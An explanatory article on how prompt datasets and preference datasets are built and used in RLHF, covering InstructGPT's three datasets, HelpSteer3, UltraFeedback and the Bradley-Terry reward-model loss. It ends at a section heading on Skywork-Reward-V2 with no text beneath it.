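# Prompt datasets and preference datasets in RLHF: what each contains and how each is used

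## Where does data enter RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. It comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but bad at following requests. For example, it may continue a question with more questions, because web pages contain many unanswered questions. Developers use RLHF, usually along with other methods, to turn such a model into an assistant.

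Classic RLHF uses a preference dataset and a prompt dataset. The preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a judgement of which response is better. The prompt dataset contains prompts but no responses to learn from. A prompt is the text a model has to respond to, including any earlier turns of a conversation, and a response is whatever a model or a person writes after it. A preliminary stage with its own data comes before either dataset is used, so the whole pipeline has three stages.

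### Three stages and what each one reads

A single everyday question is enough to show the difference. Take this prompt:

> How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?

And two possible responses:

> A: Lower it into boiling water for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap.
>
> B: Boil it until it is ready, then serve.

Most people would pick A. Nothing in B is false, but it leaves out the time, which is all the question asked for.

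The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, or demonstrations. A record for this stage pairs a prompt with one response worth copying:

```json
{"prompt": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?",
 "completion": "Lower it into boiling water for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap."}
```

The layout follows Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the data that the open-source training library TRL accepts. In TRL, "completion" means a response. For each record, the training code adjusts the model to make the tokens of the written response more probable after that prompt. The model learns to answer questions roughly as the demonstrations do, but it has only answers to copy and no information about what makes one answer better than another.

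That information arrives with the reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. Its training records hold comparisons:

```json
{"prompt": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?",
 "chosen": "Lower it into boiling water for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap.",
 "rejected": "Boil it until it is ready, then serve."}
```

Each record in a preference dataset contains two responses that a person has compared, and the field names "chosen" and "rejected" are the only record of that person's judgement. The reward model is trained to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. After enough comparisons, it can score responses that no person has read. RLHF needs this because people can't grade several hundred thousand responses as a training run produces them.

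In the last stage the language model trains against those scores. Reinforcement learning has its own word, policy, for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, and its action is the response. The record has shrunk to this:

```json
{"prompt": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?"}
```

The training code draws a prompt from the prompt dataset, and the policy writes a response. The prompt and response together are called a rollout. The response may match neither A nor B from the preference dataset; for example, the policy might write "Six and a half minutes for a large egg straight from the fridge." The reward model scores the rollout, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The training code also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. This penalty grows as the policy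 drifts from the model it started as, which discourages strange text that happens to score highly.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares this loop with ordinary reinforcement learning. When a policy learns to balance a pole on a moving cart, each push moves the cart and so creates the next situation. In standard RLHF, the rollout ends after the response, and the code draws a new prompt from the list regardless of what the response was. The prompt dataset therefore supplies every situation the policy meets during this stage. If no prompt on the list involves cooking, the policy gets no direct practice at questions about eggs.

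All three records here use the egg question only so that their formats are easy to compare. In a real project, a person might write the demonstration, the model might generate the two compared responses, and the three stages might share no prompts.

### InstructGPT's three datasets

Later work often refers back to InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its pretrained model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI took a method that others had used for narrower tasks, such as summarising, and applied it to following written requests in general. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, to write demonstrations and compare responses. Labelers preferred output from the largest InstructGPT model to output from a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time.

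*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes three datasets, with about 13,000 training prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. The last set is usually called the PPO set, after the algorithm used in that stage, proximal policy optimization. An appendix to the longer version of the paper breaks the training sets down by who wrote the prompts. In that breakdown, "customers" are people who used OpenAI's models through its API, the service that gives outside users access to them.

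| Training set | What accompanies each prompt | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | one demonstration | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Labelers wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, 20% of the reward model prompts and none of the PPO prompts. The difference is mostly due to timing. At the start, OpenAI had few instructions to train on because customers rarely sent them to GPT-3 and had little reason to. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, some followed use cases that people had described when applying for API access, and some were instructions with several worked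 examples. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021, and customers then began to send instructions.

Those customer prompts came only from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice warned users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. OpenAI left out data from customers running the models in their own products because consent was easier to obtain on the Playground. It also removed prompts with personal information from the training data, dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and capped prompts from any one source at about 200.

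All three totals count prompts, which makes the datasets look more alike than they are. For the reward model, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,207 prompts yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million preference pairs, minus ties, which the team discarded. The PPO set contains no pairs or responses. The policy generated its own responses during training, which ran for 256,000 rollouts, or about eight per prompt. For the SFT set, when a labeler had written an instruction with several worked examples, the team made multiple records from it by varying which examples went into the prompt, so the 11,295 prompts came from a smaller number of separate labeler instructions.

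The reward model and PPO sets are similar in size, at 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, but they required very different amounts of human work. Labelers wrote answers for the SFT set and did tens of thousands of ranking tasks for the reward model. They did no work for the PPO set, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "without any human labels".

Data also crossed between the stages of InstructGPT's training. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward model score on held-out prompts, so the comparisons used to train the reward model also influenced the choice of SFT model. They reused the demonstrations to shift the reward scores so that demonstrations averaged zero. Most of the compared responses came from SFT models, but some came from policies already trained with PPO, because a team can repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons on the current policy, training a new reward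 model, and training a new policy. The main InstructGPT models also trained on ordinary pretraining text during the PPO stage, with eight pretraining examples for every rollout, to limit the decline in performance that RLHF caused on standard language benchmarks.

### Keeping users apart

Researchers test a model on prompts it did not train on to find out whether it has learned anything general. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so a customer with prompts in the training data had none in the validation or test sets. A customer who is building a tool to summarise support calls might send a hundred prompts that differ only in the call, and a random split would put near-copies in both the training and test data.

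The longer version of the paper is inconsistent about whether the split and the cap of 200 prompts were by user ID, as in its main text, or by organisation, as in an appendix. The difference matters a little, because a split by user could put two colleagues with separate accounts and similar prompts on opposite sides. Either way, the held-out prompts came from fewer customers than the training prompts. Customers averaged about six prompts each in the PPO training set and about 32 in its validation set, which works out at roughly 5,200 and 500 customers. Prompts were spread more evenly in the final test set, at under two per customer.

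The reward model and the policy may have trained on some of the same prompts. Both training sets drew on the same Playground traffic, and the split only separates training customers from test customers. As Lambert notes, the paper does not document whether prompts from other stages reappeared in the PPO set.

### Two symbols for two datasets

A paper from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington has a compact notation for the data that comes after SFT. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write $D_R$ for the preference data that trains the reward model and $D_\pi$ for the policy training prompts, $\pi$ being the usual letter for a policy. An entry in $D_R$ has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. An entry in $D_\pi$ is just $x$. (The SFT data gets no symbol, because their experiments start from a model that has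 already been through SFT.) The goal of the last stage is then

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\pi,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[R_\psi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

For each prompt $x$ drawn from $D_\pi$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes a response $y$, and the reward model $R_\psi$ scores it. Training maximizes the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model the policy started from. $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

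$D_R$ does not appear anywhere in that formula. By the time policy training begins, everything the pipeline has taken from the comparisons is inside $R_\psi$. **Judgements of which response is better enter through $D_R$, and $D_\pi$ decides where the policy practises.**

Suppose a team finds that its model gives poor cooking advice. The team could add 5,000 cooking prompts to $D_\pi$. The policy would then write many more cooking answers during training, and the existing reward model would score them, but how well it did so would still depend on what it had learned from $D_R$. The new prompts would add no information about what makes cooking advice good. Alternatively, the team could collect 5,000 comparisons of cooking answers, add them to $D_R$ and retrain the reward model. That would improve the scoring of cooking answers, but if $D_\pi$ had no cooking prompts, the policy would rarely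 write answers that the better scoring could affect. The team probably needs some of each, though comparisons take more work to collect because each one requires a judgement, unlike a prompt.

Many current pipelines change this route. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) follows SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning on rewards that can be checked. The model in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes from SFT straight to reinforcement learning with rewards from checking programs. Other pipelines still use a reward model. In *FLOORA* (2026), the reward for an architectural design model combines a reward model's score with checked rewards. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the main reward comes from a model that compares two responses and picks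 the better one.

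## What does a preference dataset contain?

A preference dataset starts as a list of prompts, as a prompt dataset does. The team building it then samples two or more responses to each prompt, has people or a model judge them, and turns the judgements into preference pairs. The choices made in these steps affect what a reward model can learn, but few of those choices are visible in the finished file of chosen and rejected responses.

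### From prompts to pairs

Many teams take their prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA built with prompts from two such collections. ShareGPT has about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered up to April 2023, and WildChat-1M has a million conversations, running to April 2024. The code and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, and the general and science prompts came from WildChat-1M.

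Many of these prompts are long because they include earlier turns. ChatGPT had written the assistant's side of those turns, so the team replaced ChatGPT's text with text from other models. Annotators judged only the final reply. The average context was 2,638 characters long, and the average response was 1,695.

The next choice is which models write the responses. If one strong model wrote every good response and one weak model wrote every bad one, a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's habits, such as its headings or friendly openings, without judging quality. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *UltraFeedback*. Their pool of 17 models included three sizes of the same Llama 2 chat model, so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. For each of 63,967 prompts, they picked four models at random and gave each a short principle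 to follow, such as one about honesty or helpfulness, to make the responses more varied.

Then someone has to judge. NVIDIA had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a six-point scale. A score of −3 meant that the first response was much better, −2 better and −1 slightly better, and the positive numbers meant the same for the second response. Annotators could also mark that neither response was valid, and they wrote a sentence or two to explain their choice. With invented scores, a simplified record for the egg question would look like this:

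```json
{"prompt": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?",
 "response_1": "Lower it into boiling water for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap.",
 "response_2": "Boil it until it is ready, then serve.",
 "scores": [-3, -2, -2]}
```

The average is −2.33, which rounds to −2. Response 1 therefore becomes "chosen", response 2 becomes "rejected", and the scores disappear.

### What a pair leaves out

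If the annotator only picks the better of two responses, a chosen-rejected pair records the whole judgement. But the judgement is relative, so the chosen response can still be bad. To address this, NVIDIA removed every comparison that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response.

A pair also doesn't distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. This loses information, although strength scores are hard to compare. Annotators supplied by Scale AI made HelpSteer3's general, science and code comparisons, and their scores clustered near −2 and 2. Annotators supplied by another company, Translated, made the multilingual comparisons, and their scores clustered near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained annotators to judge more or less firmly, or that ShareGPT's older and simpler prompts led to responses that were closer in quality. If the first explanation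 is right, a 2 from one company could describe the same gap as a 1 from the other.

Preference datasets usually leave out ties. HelpSteer3's scale has no zero, but the dataset contains ties because of how NVIDIA combined the scores. For each comparison, NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to each other, discarded the comparison if those three were more than 2 points apart, and rounded their average. The average can round to zero only if the scores are 1, 1, −1 or −1, −1, 1. Every tie is therefore a two-to-one split between people who all thought the difference was slight, and a majority vote would have turned it into a preference pair. NVIDIA published the ties but left them out of reward model training. OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's labelers to mark ties, then dropped them. Ties can be informative, though. If people can't choose between a short answer and a chatty one, chattiness probably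 doesn't matter much for that prompt.

Ratings by aspect lose the most information when they are reduced to a preference pair. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Suppose one answer to the egg question gives the right time and some good tips about peeling, but wrongly adds that brown eggs need two minutes longer than white ones. Another answer just reads "Six minutes." The first might get 5, 2, 4 and 5, an average of 4, and the second 4, 5, 4 and 2, an average of 3.75. The first answer then becomes the chosen one, and the pair doesn't record its much lower score for truthfulness.

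Labelers who give a single overall verdict also weigh one quality against another, and their instructions affect how they do this. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers put helpfulness first when they judged InstructGPT's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same two responses could therefore have received opposite labels at different points in the project, so anyone who reuses a preference dataset needs its annotation guidelines as well as the pairs.

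### Counting the pairs in a ranking

Ranking several responses at once gives many pairs from one task. Each of $K$ responses can be compared with $K-1$ others, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

With $K$ between 4 and 9, this gives the 6 to 36 pairs per prompt behind InstructGPT's total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million.

The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgements. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking implies that A beats C. Nine responses can be put in 9! = 362,880 orders, so a full ranking carries about 18.5 bits, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry 36.

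Each response appears in $K-1$ pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, this overlap caused the reward model to overfit, or begin to memorise the training examples, after a single pass through the data. OpenAI fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step. This also took less computation, because the model only had to process each response once.

Splitting a ranking into pairs also makes the word "rejected" misleading. In a ranking of nine, the second-best response is rejected in one pair and chosen in seven, and the fifth-best is rejected in four and chosen in four.

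The number of pairs is a poor measure of a preference dataset's size. UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, which could give up to 383,802 pairs. Cui and colleagues count only 340,025, probably because many responses had equal scores. Ivison and colleagues trained on 60,908 pairs from UltraFeedback, roughly one per prompt.

### Four datasets compared

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Pairs |
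|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Simple prompts in English | A few early models | Crowdworkers | About 159,000 |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Six public datasets | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 ratings on four aspects | 340,025 |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | ShareGPT and WildChat | Two per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | Three to five people per comparison | 40,476, including ties |
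| Nemotron-Cascade mixture (2025) | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and in-house data | Those datasets' responses, plus new ones from two DeepSeek models | People for the first two; by design for the new pairs | About 82,000 |

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), from the AI company Anthropic, was one of the first preference datasets to cover general requests rather than a single task such as summarising. Wang and colleagues consider its quality low by current standards, because the responses came from a few weak models and there was little quality control over the crowdworkers. They are comparing it with their own product, but no one disputes that the models are old.

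UltraFeedback replaced the crowdworkers with GPT-4. This made it possible to collect over a million scores and comments, but the labels could only be as good as GPT-4's judgement. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of 86.0% for GPT-4 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. The best reward models score well above that. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that GPT-4 favours its own writing, which is a particular concern for UltraFeedback because GPT-4 was one of the 17 models whose responses it judged.

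HelpSteer3 used human annotators and required qualifications for the harder subjects: a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. Annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

The fourth dataset contains 82,000 pairs and trained the reward model for Nemotron-Cascade, a family of reasoning models that NVIDIA built in 2025. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, started with about 10,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 40,000 from its successor, HelpSteer3. Dropping the ties cut the 40,000 to 36,000. Another 36,000 or so pairs came from the team's own data.

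To make new pairs, the team had the stronger of two models write the bad response and the weaker one write the good response. If the stronger model wrote the good response, the two would differ in fluency, detail and layout as well as correctness, so a reward model could choose the right one without checking whether it answers the question. With the roles reversed, the more polished response tends to be the wrong choice.

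A strong model doesn't normally write bad answers, so to get them, the team had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt to be slightly off-topic. The stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 then answered the rewritten prompt, and the team used that answer as the rejected response to the original. For the egg question, the rewritten prompt might ask how long to boil an egg for a *firm* yolk. The stronger model would clearly and accurately answer about eleven minutes, which doesn't help someone who wants a soft yolk. The weaker DeepSeek-V3 would answer the original question, and its answer would be the chosen response.

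The label for each of these pairs follows from how the team made the two responses, so nobody compares them. The label is correct only if the rewritten prompt is different enough that its answer is wrong for the original, so the team checked the rewrites by hand and with a language model. The team also tried asking strong models for subtly wrong answers, but that didn't work.

### How often annotators agree

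People often differ about which of two decent responses is better, so a pair that records one person's choice reflects that person's taste as well as the quality of the responses. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other only 73 ± 4% of the time, so carelessness among contractors doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

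HelpSteer3's figure measures something different, although it looks much better. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weighting squares the distance between two scores, so a −3 against a 3 counts nine times as much as disagreement as a −1 against a 1. Two people who slightly prefer opposite responses therefore lower the kappa only a little. The team also calculated the kappa after removing outlying scores and the most disputed comparisons. It shows that the published scores are consistent with each other, but not how often two annotators would agree on a new comparison.

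Achieving that consistency took three to five judgements per comparison, each with a written reason, or between about 121,000 and 202,000 judgements for the 40,476 published comparisons. The discarded comparisons required additional judgements. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

### Which datasets train better models?

In 2024, Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback twice because they tested two ways of labelling it. They took one model, the 13-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 2, and trained a copy on each dataset with DPO, so no reward model was involved. They then tested every copy on 11 benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction-following. These are some of the results:

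| Training data | Source of labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspect ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 57.8 |
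| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Volunteers | 34,269 | 51.5 |

More pairs did not reliably give a better model. HelpSteer, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs. Preference pairs seem to change the way a model answers much more than its factual knowledge. The best dataset raised truthfulness scores from 56.6 to 69.3 and instruction-following scores from 44.2 to 52.8, but factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the starting model's on every dataset.

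Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots, cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. The labels may have recorded those preferences accurately but still been poor data for training a safe model.

The ranking doesn't show why UltraFeedback won, because the datasets differ in their prompts, responses, labels and size all at once. Ivison and colleagues attribute much of its success to rating each aspect separately. The two UltraFeedback rows differ only in their labels, but they aren't a clean test of this explanation because GPT-4 produced the two sets of ratings under different conditions. Cui and colleagues explain that it saw all four responses together when it rated the aspects, but only one at a time when it gave overall ratings. The 0.7-point advantage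 of the aspect ratings could come from seeing the responses side by side.

In a newer comparison of this kind, *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) covered fewer datasets (five) but trained eight models with DPO and tested them on 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, a general-purpose mixture, gave the highest average score for all eight models. On a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4. TuluDPO is much larger than the other four datasets and includes a good deal of UltraFeedback, so UltraFeedback's lower score doesn't show that its pairs are bad.

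The same researchers also checked the labels by scoring both responses in every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, the model scored the chosen response higher only 70–80% of the time. The exception was a dataset of code, where mistakes are easier to spot. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. It disagreed with the labels about as often as InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other, and some of the pairs contain nearly identical responses.

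Djuhera and colleagues tested whether the doubtful pairs matter by building a new mixture from all five datasets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts whose chosen response the reward model also preferred, then removed the lowest-scoring and duplicate pairs. Training the Llama model on the remaining 170,000 pairs gave an average score of 54.2, barely higher than with TuluDPO, and worse results on coding and instruction-following. They then added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, followed by 3,000 pairs for information-seeking and reasoning. The final version, UltraMix, reached 56.0 and outperformed TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. The last 3,000 pairs raised the average on every model, although the original filter would have removed them because their prompts were rated only "average".

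## How does a reward model learn from preference pairs?

A preference pair records which of two responses somebody preferred, but doesn't score either one. A reward model trained on such pairs has to output a score for any response to any prompt. The usual way to learn scores from these preferences is to use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number, the score, whereas an ordinary language model's last layer turns the state at each position into probabilities for the next token. OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model this way from a 6-billion-parameter SFT model, having found that training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable. A reward model reads one response at a time, so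 the training code runs it twice for each pair, once on the chosen response and once on the rejected one, then compares the two scores.

### From two scores to a probability

Bradley and Terry gave each item in a comparison a positive strength $p$ and assumed that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 3 would beat an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers, so reward modelling uses $p = e^r$, where $r$ is the score. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, whose scores are $r_c$ and $r_r$, this gives

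$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}} = \sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

The second step divides the top and bottom by $e^{r_c}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a probability close to 1.

Training looks for the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is the product of the probabilities for the separate pairs. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into something to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore

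$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

In code, as Lambert shows, it takes one line:

```python
loss = -logsigmoid(rewards_chosen - rewards_rejected).mean()
```

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the six-minute answer to the egg question a score of 1.2 and the "until it is ready" answer a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model's probability that a person would choose the six-minute answer is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The annotator did choose it, so the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$.

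The score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so a difference of 0.8 corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1. A single pair doesn't show whether the win was narrow, but a reward model can recover some of that information from many similar pairs. If annotators prefer the more specific answer in seven out of ten similar comparisons, the average loss is lowest at a score difference of 0.85. If they prefer it in nine out of ten, the loss is lowest at 2.2.

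Teams that have ratings of preference strength can also use them directly in the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference before applying the sigmoid, so that the chosen response had to outscore the rejected one by more when annotators strongly preferred it. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the models grew.

### Which way the scores move

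The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -\big(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_r} = 1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

Training moves against the gradient, which raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one. The gradient has the same size for both scores, which in the egg example is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If training could change the scores directly, with a step size of 1, they would become 1.51 and 0.09. The probability would rise to 0.81 and the loss would fall to 0.22. But training changes the model's weights, which are used to compute every score, so an update on eggs also slightly changes the scores of answers about rice. This is how the model can learn to score responses that nobody has compared.

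The force depends on how well the model already ranks the pair:

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Force on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A pair has almost no effect on training if the reward model already ranks it as labeled by a wide margin. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels have the most effect, which is useful when the labels are right. When a label is wrong, its effect grows as the model improves, because a better model ranks the pair against that label by a wider margin.

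### Adding 10 to both scores

Adding 10 to both scores in the egg example makes them 11.2 and 10.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability remains 0.69 and the loss 0.37. The gradient is also the same, so training does not tend to bring the two scores back down.

The added number can also differ from prompt to prompt. Let $C(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and define a second reward function

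$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$$

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so $C(x)$ cancels when the loss subtracts one score from the other. **Preference pairs therefore constrain only the differences between scores for the same prompt, not the overall level of those scores.** If the same model scores two limericks about a heron at 5.0 and 4.1, its training doesn't justify concluding that the worse limerick is a better response than the six-minute egg answer.

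This freedom does little harm in reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes a proof that two reward functions have the same best policy under the usual objective with a KL penalty if they differ only by some $C(x)$, a term that depends only on the prompt. The policy only chooses among responses to a given prompt, and $C(x)$ raises or lowers all their rewards equally. $C(x)$ can still make the policy's updates noisier, so reinforcement learning algorithms usually subtract an estimate of the typical reward. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that demonstrations averaged zero, which was harmless for the same reason. The shift used one constant for every prompt, so it didn't put different prompts on a common scale.

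Comparing scores across prompts causes problems. A team that keeps every response scoring above 3 might keep both limericks, even if they are bad, and discard a good answer about eggs. Average rewards for different topics are hard to compare for the same reason.

Applying a nonlinear transformation to the scores causes a subtler version of the problem. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) uses a curve that flattens at high scores, so that a policy gets less credit for improving responses that are already good. Where a response falls on the curve depends on $C(x)$, the arbitrary offset for each prompt, so the method first subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels $C(x)$. The difference is the log-odds that a person would prefer the response to the reference. For harmlessness, the reference is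 a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the reference score is roughly the 85th percentile of the scores of the SFT model's own responses to that prompt.

Annotators could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. In a comparison across prompts, $C(x)$ no longer cancels, so the data would constrain how reward levels compare between prompts. The paper also argues that such responses tend to differ more in quality, which should make the labels more reliable. But an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a decent limerick is better than a decent cooking tip, and it isn't obvious what "better" means in that comparison.

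### What the levels look like in practice

The loss doesn't constrain $C(x)$, but the levels a trained reward model assigns still follow patterns, because the same weights score every prompt. Two wordings of the egg question will usually get similar levels. Features that raise a response's score on one prompt, such as answering the question directly, tend to raise scores on other prompts too, so a prompt whose responses are all good may get a high level. A prompt may also get a high level because of its topic or length, and no pair in the training data would correct that.

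Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how useful the levels of reward scores are for comparing responses across prompts. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored all the responses, and for each model they kept the highest-scoring 30% of the whole pool. The average human rating would be 2.83 if responses were chosen at random and 3.73 if they were chosen by the human ratings. The reward models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, so the raw scores were clearly useful across prompts.

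The researchers then removed most of the level by subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of 12 separately generated responses. This doesn't change the ranking within each prompt, but it lowered the quality of the selection for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had learned from ratings of single responses, which contain information about levels. But the largest drop was in Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had learned only from pairs. The quality of its selection fell from about 3.27 to 2.94, not far above random choice.

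A model trained on pairs can therefore learn useful levels without being taught them directly, but they are much less reliable than its rankings. The six models' selections fell short of the best possible one almost entirely because they took too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. Mistakes in ranking responses to the same prompt accounted for only 0.04 to 0.06 points. Training with direct information about levels also helps. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on HelpSteer2, those that learned to match the actual ratings selected responses 0.18 points better than those trained on the same pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

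### Batches and epochs

When OpenAI shuffled InstructGPT's pairs together, the reward model overfit because it trained on each response too many times. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model's weights were updated eight separate times on the same text. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch, which is one pass through the data. Training on each response eight times within one epoch had much the same effect as running extra epochs.

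OpenAI's fix, a single training step for all of a prompt's pairs, combines those eight changes into one. The loss for a prompt with $K$ responses is the average over its pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_c,\,y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

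Most teams still train reward models for one epoch to avoid overfitting, as Lambert notes, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second epoch sometimes helps. They trained reward models with various settings and kept the best one for each combination of starting model and preference data. Eight of these 18 models had trained for two epochs. Because each was the best of several runs with different settings, the count doesn't show how much the second epoch contributed, but it does show that two epochs needn't ruin a reward model.

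The two findings are compatible. Malik and colleagues used ordinary pairs, with two responses per prompt, so two epochs meant about two updates per response. InstructGPT's shuffled rankings could produce eight updates per response in a single epoch. How often the model trains on the same text matters, and the number of epochs may not reflect it. A team can score held-out pairs after each epoch and stop training when the results get worse.

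### Skywork-Reward-V2 and the value of checking labels

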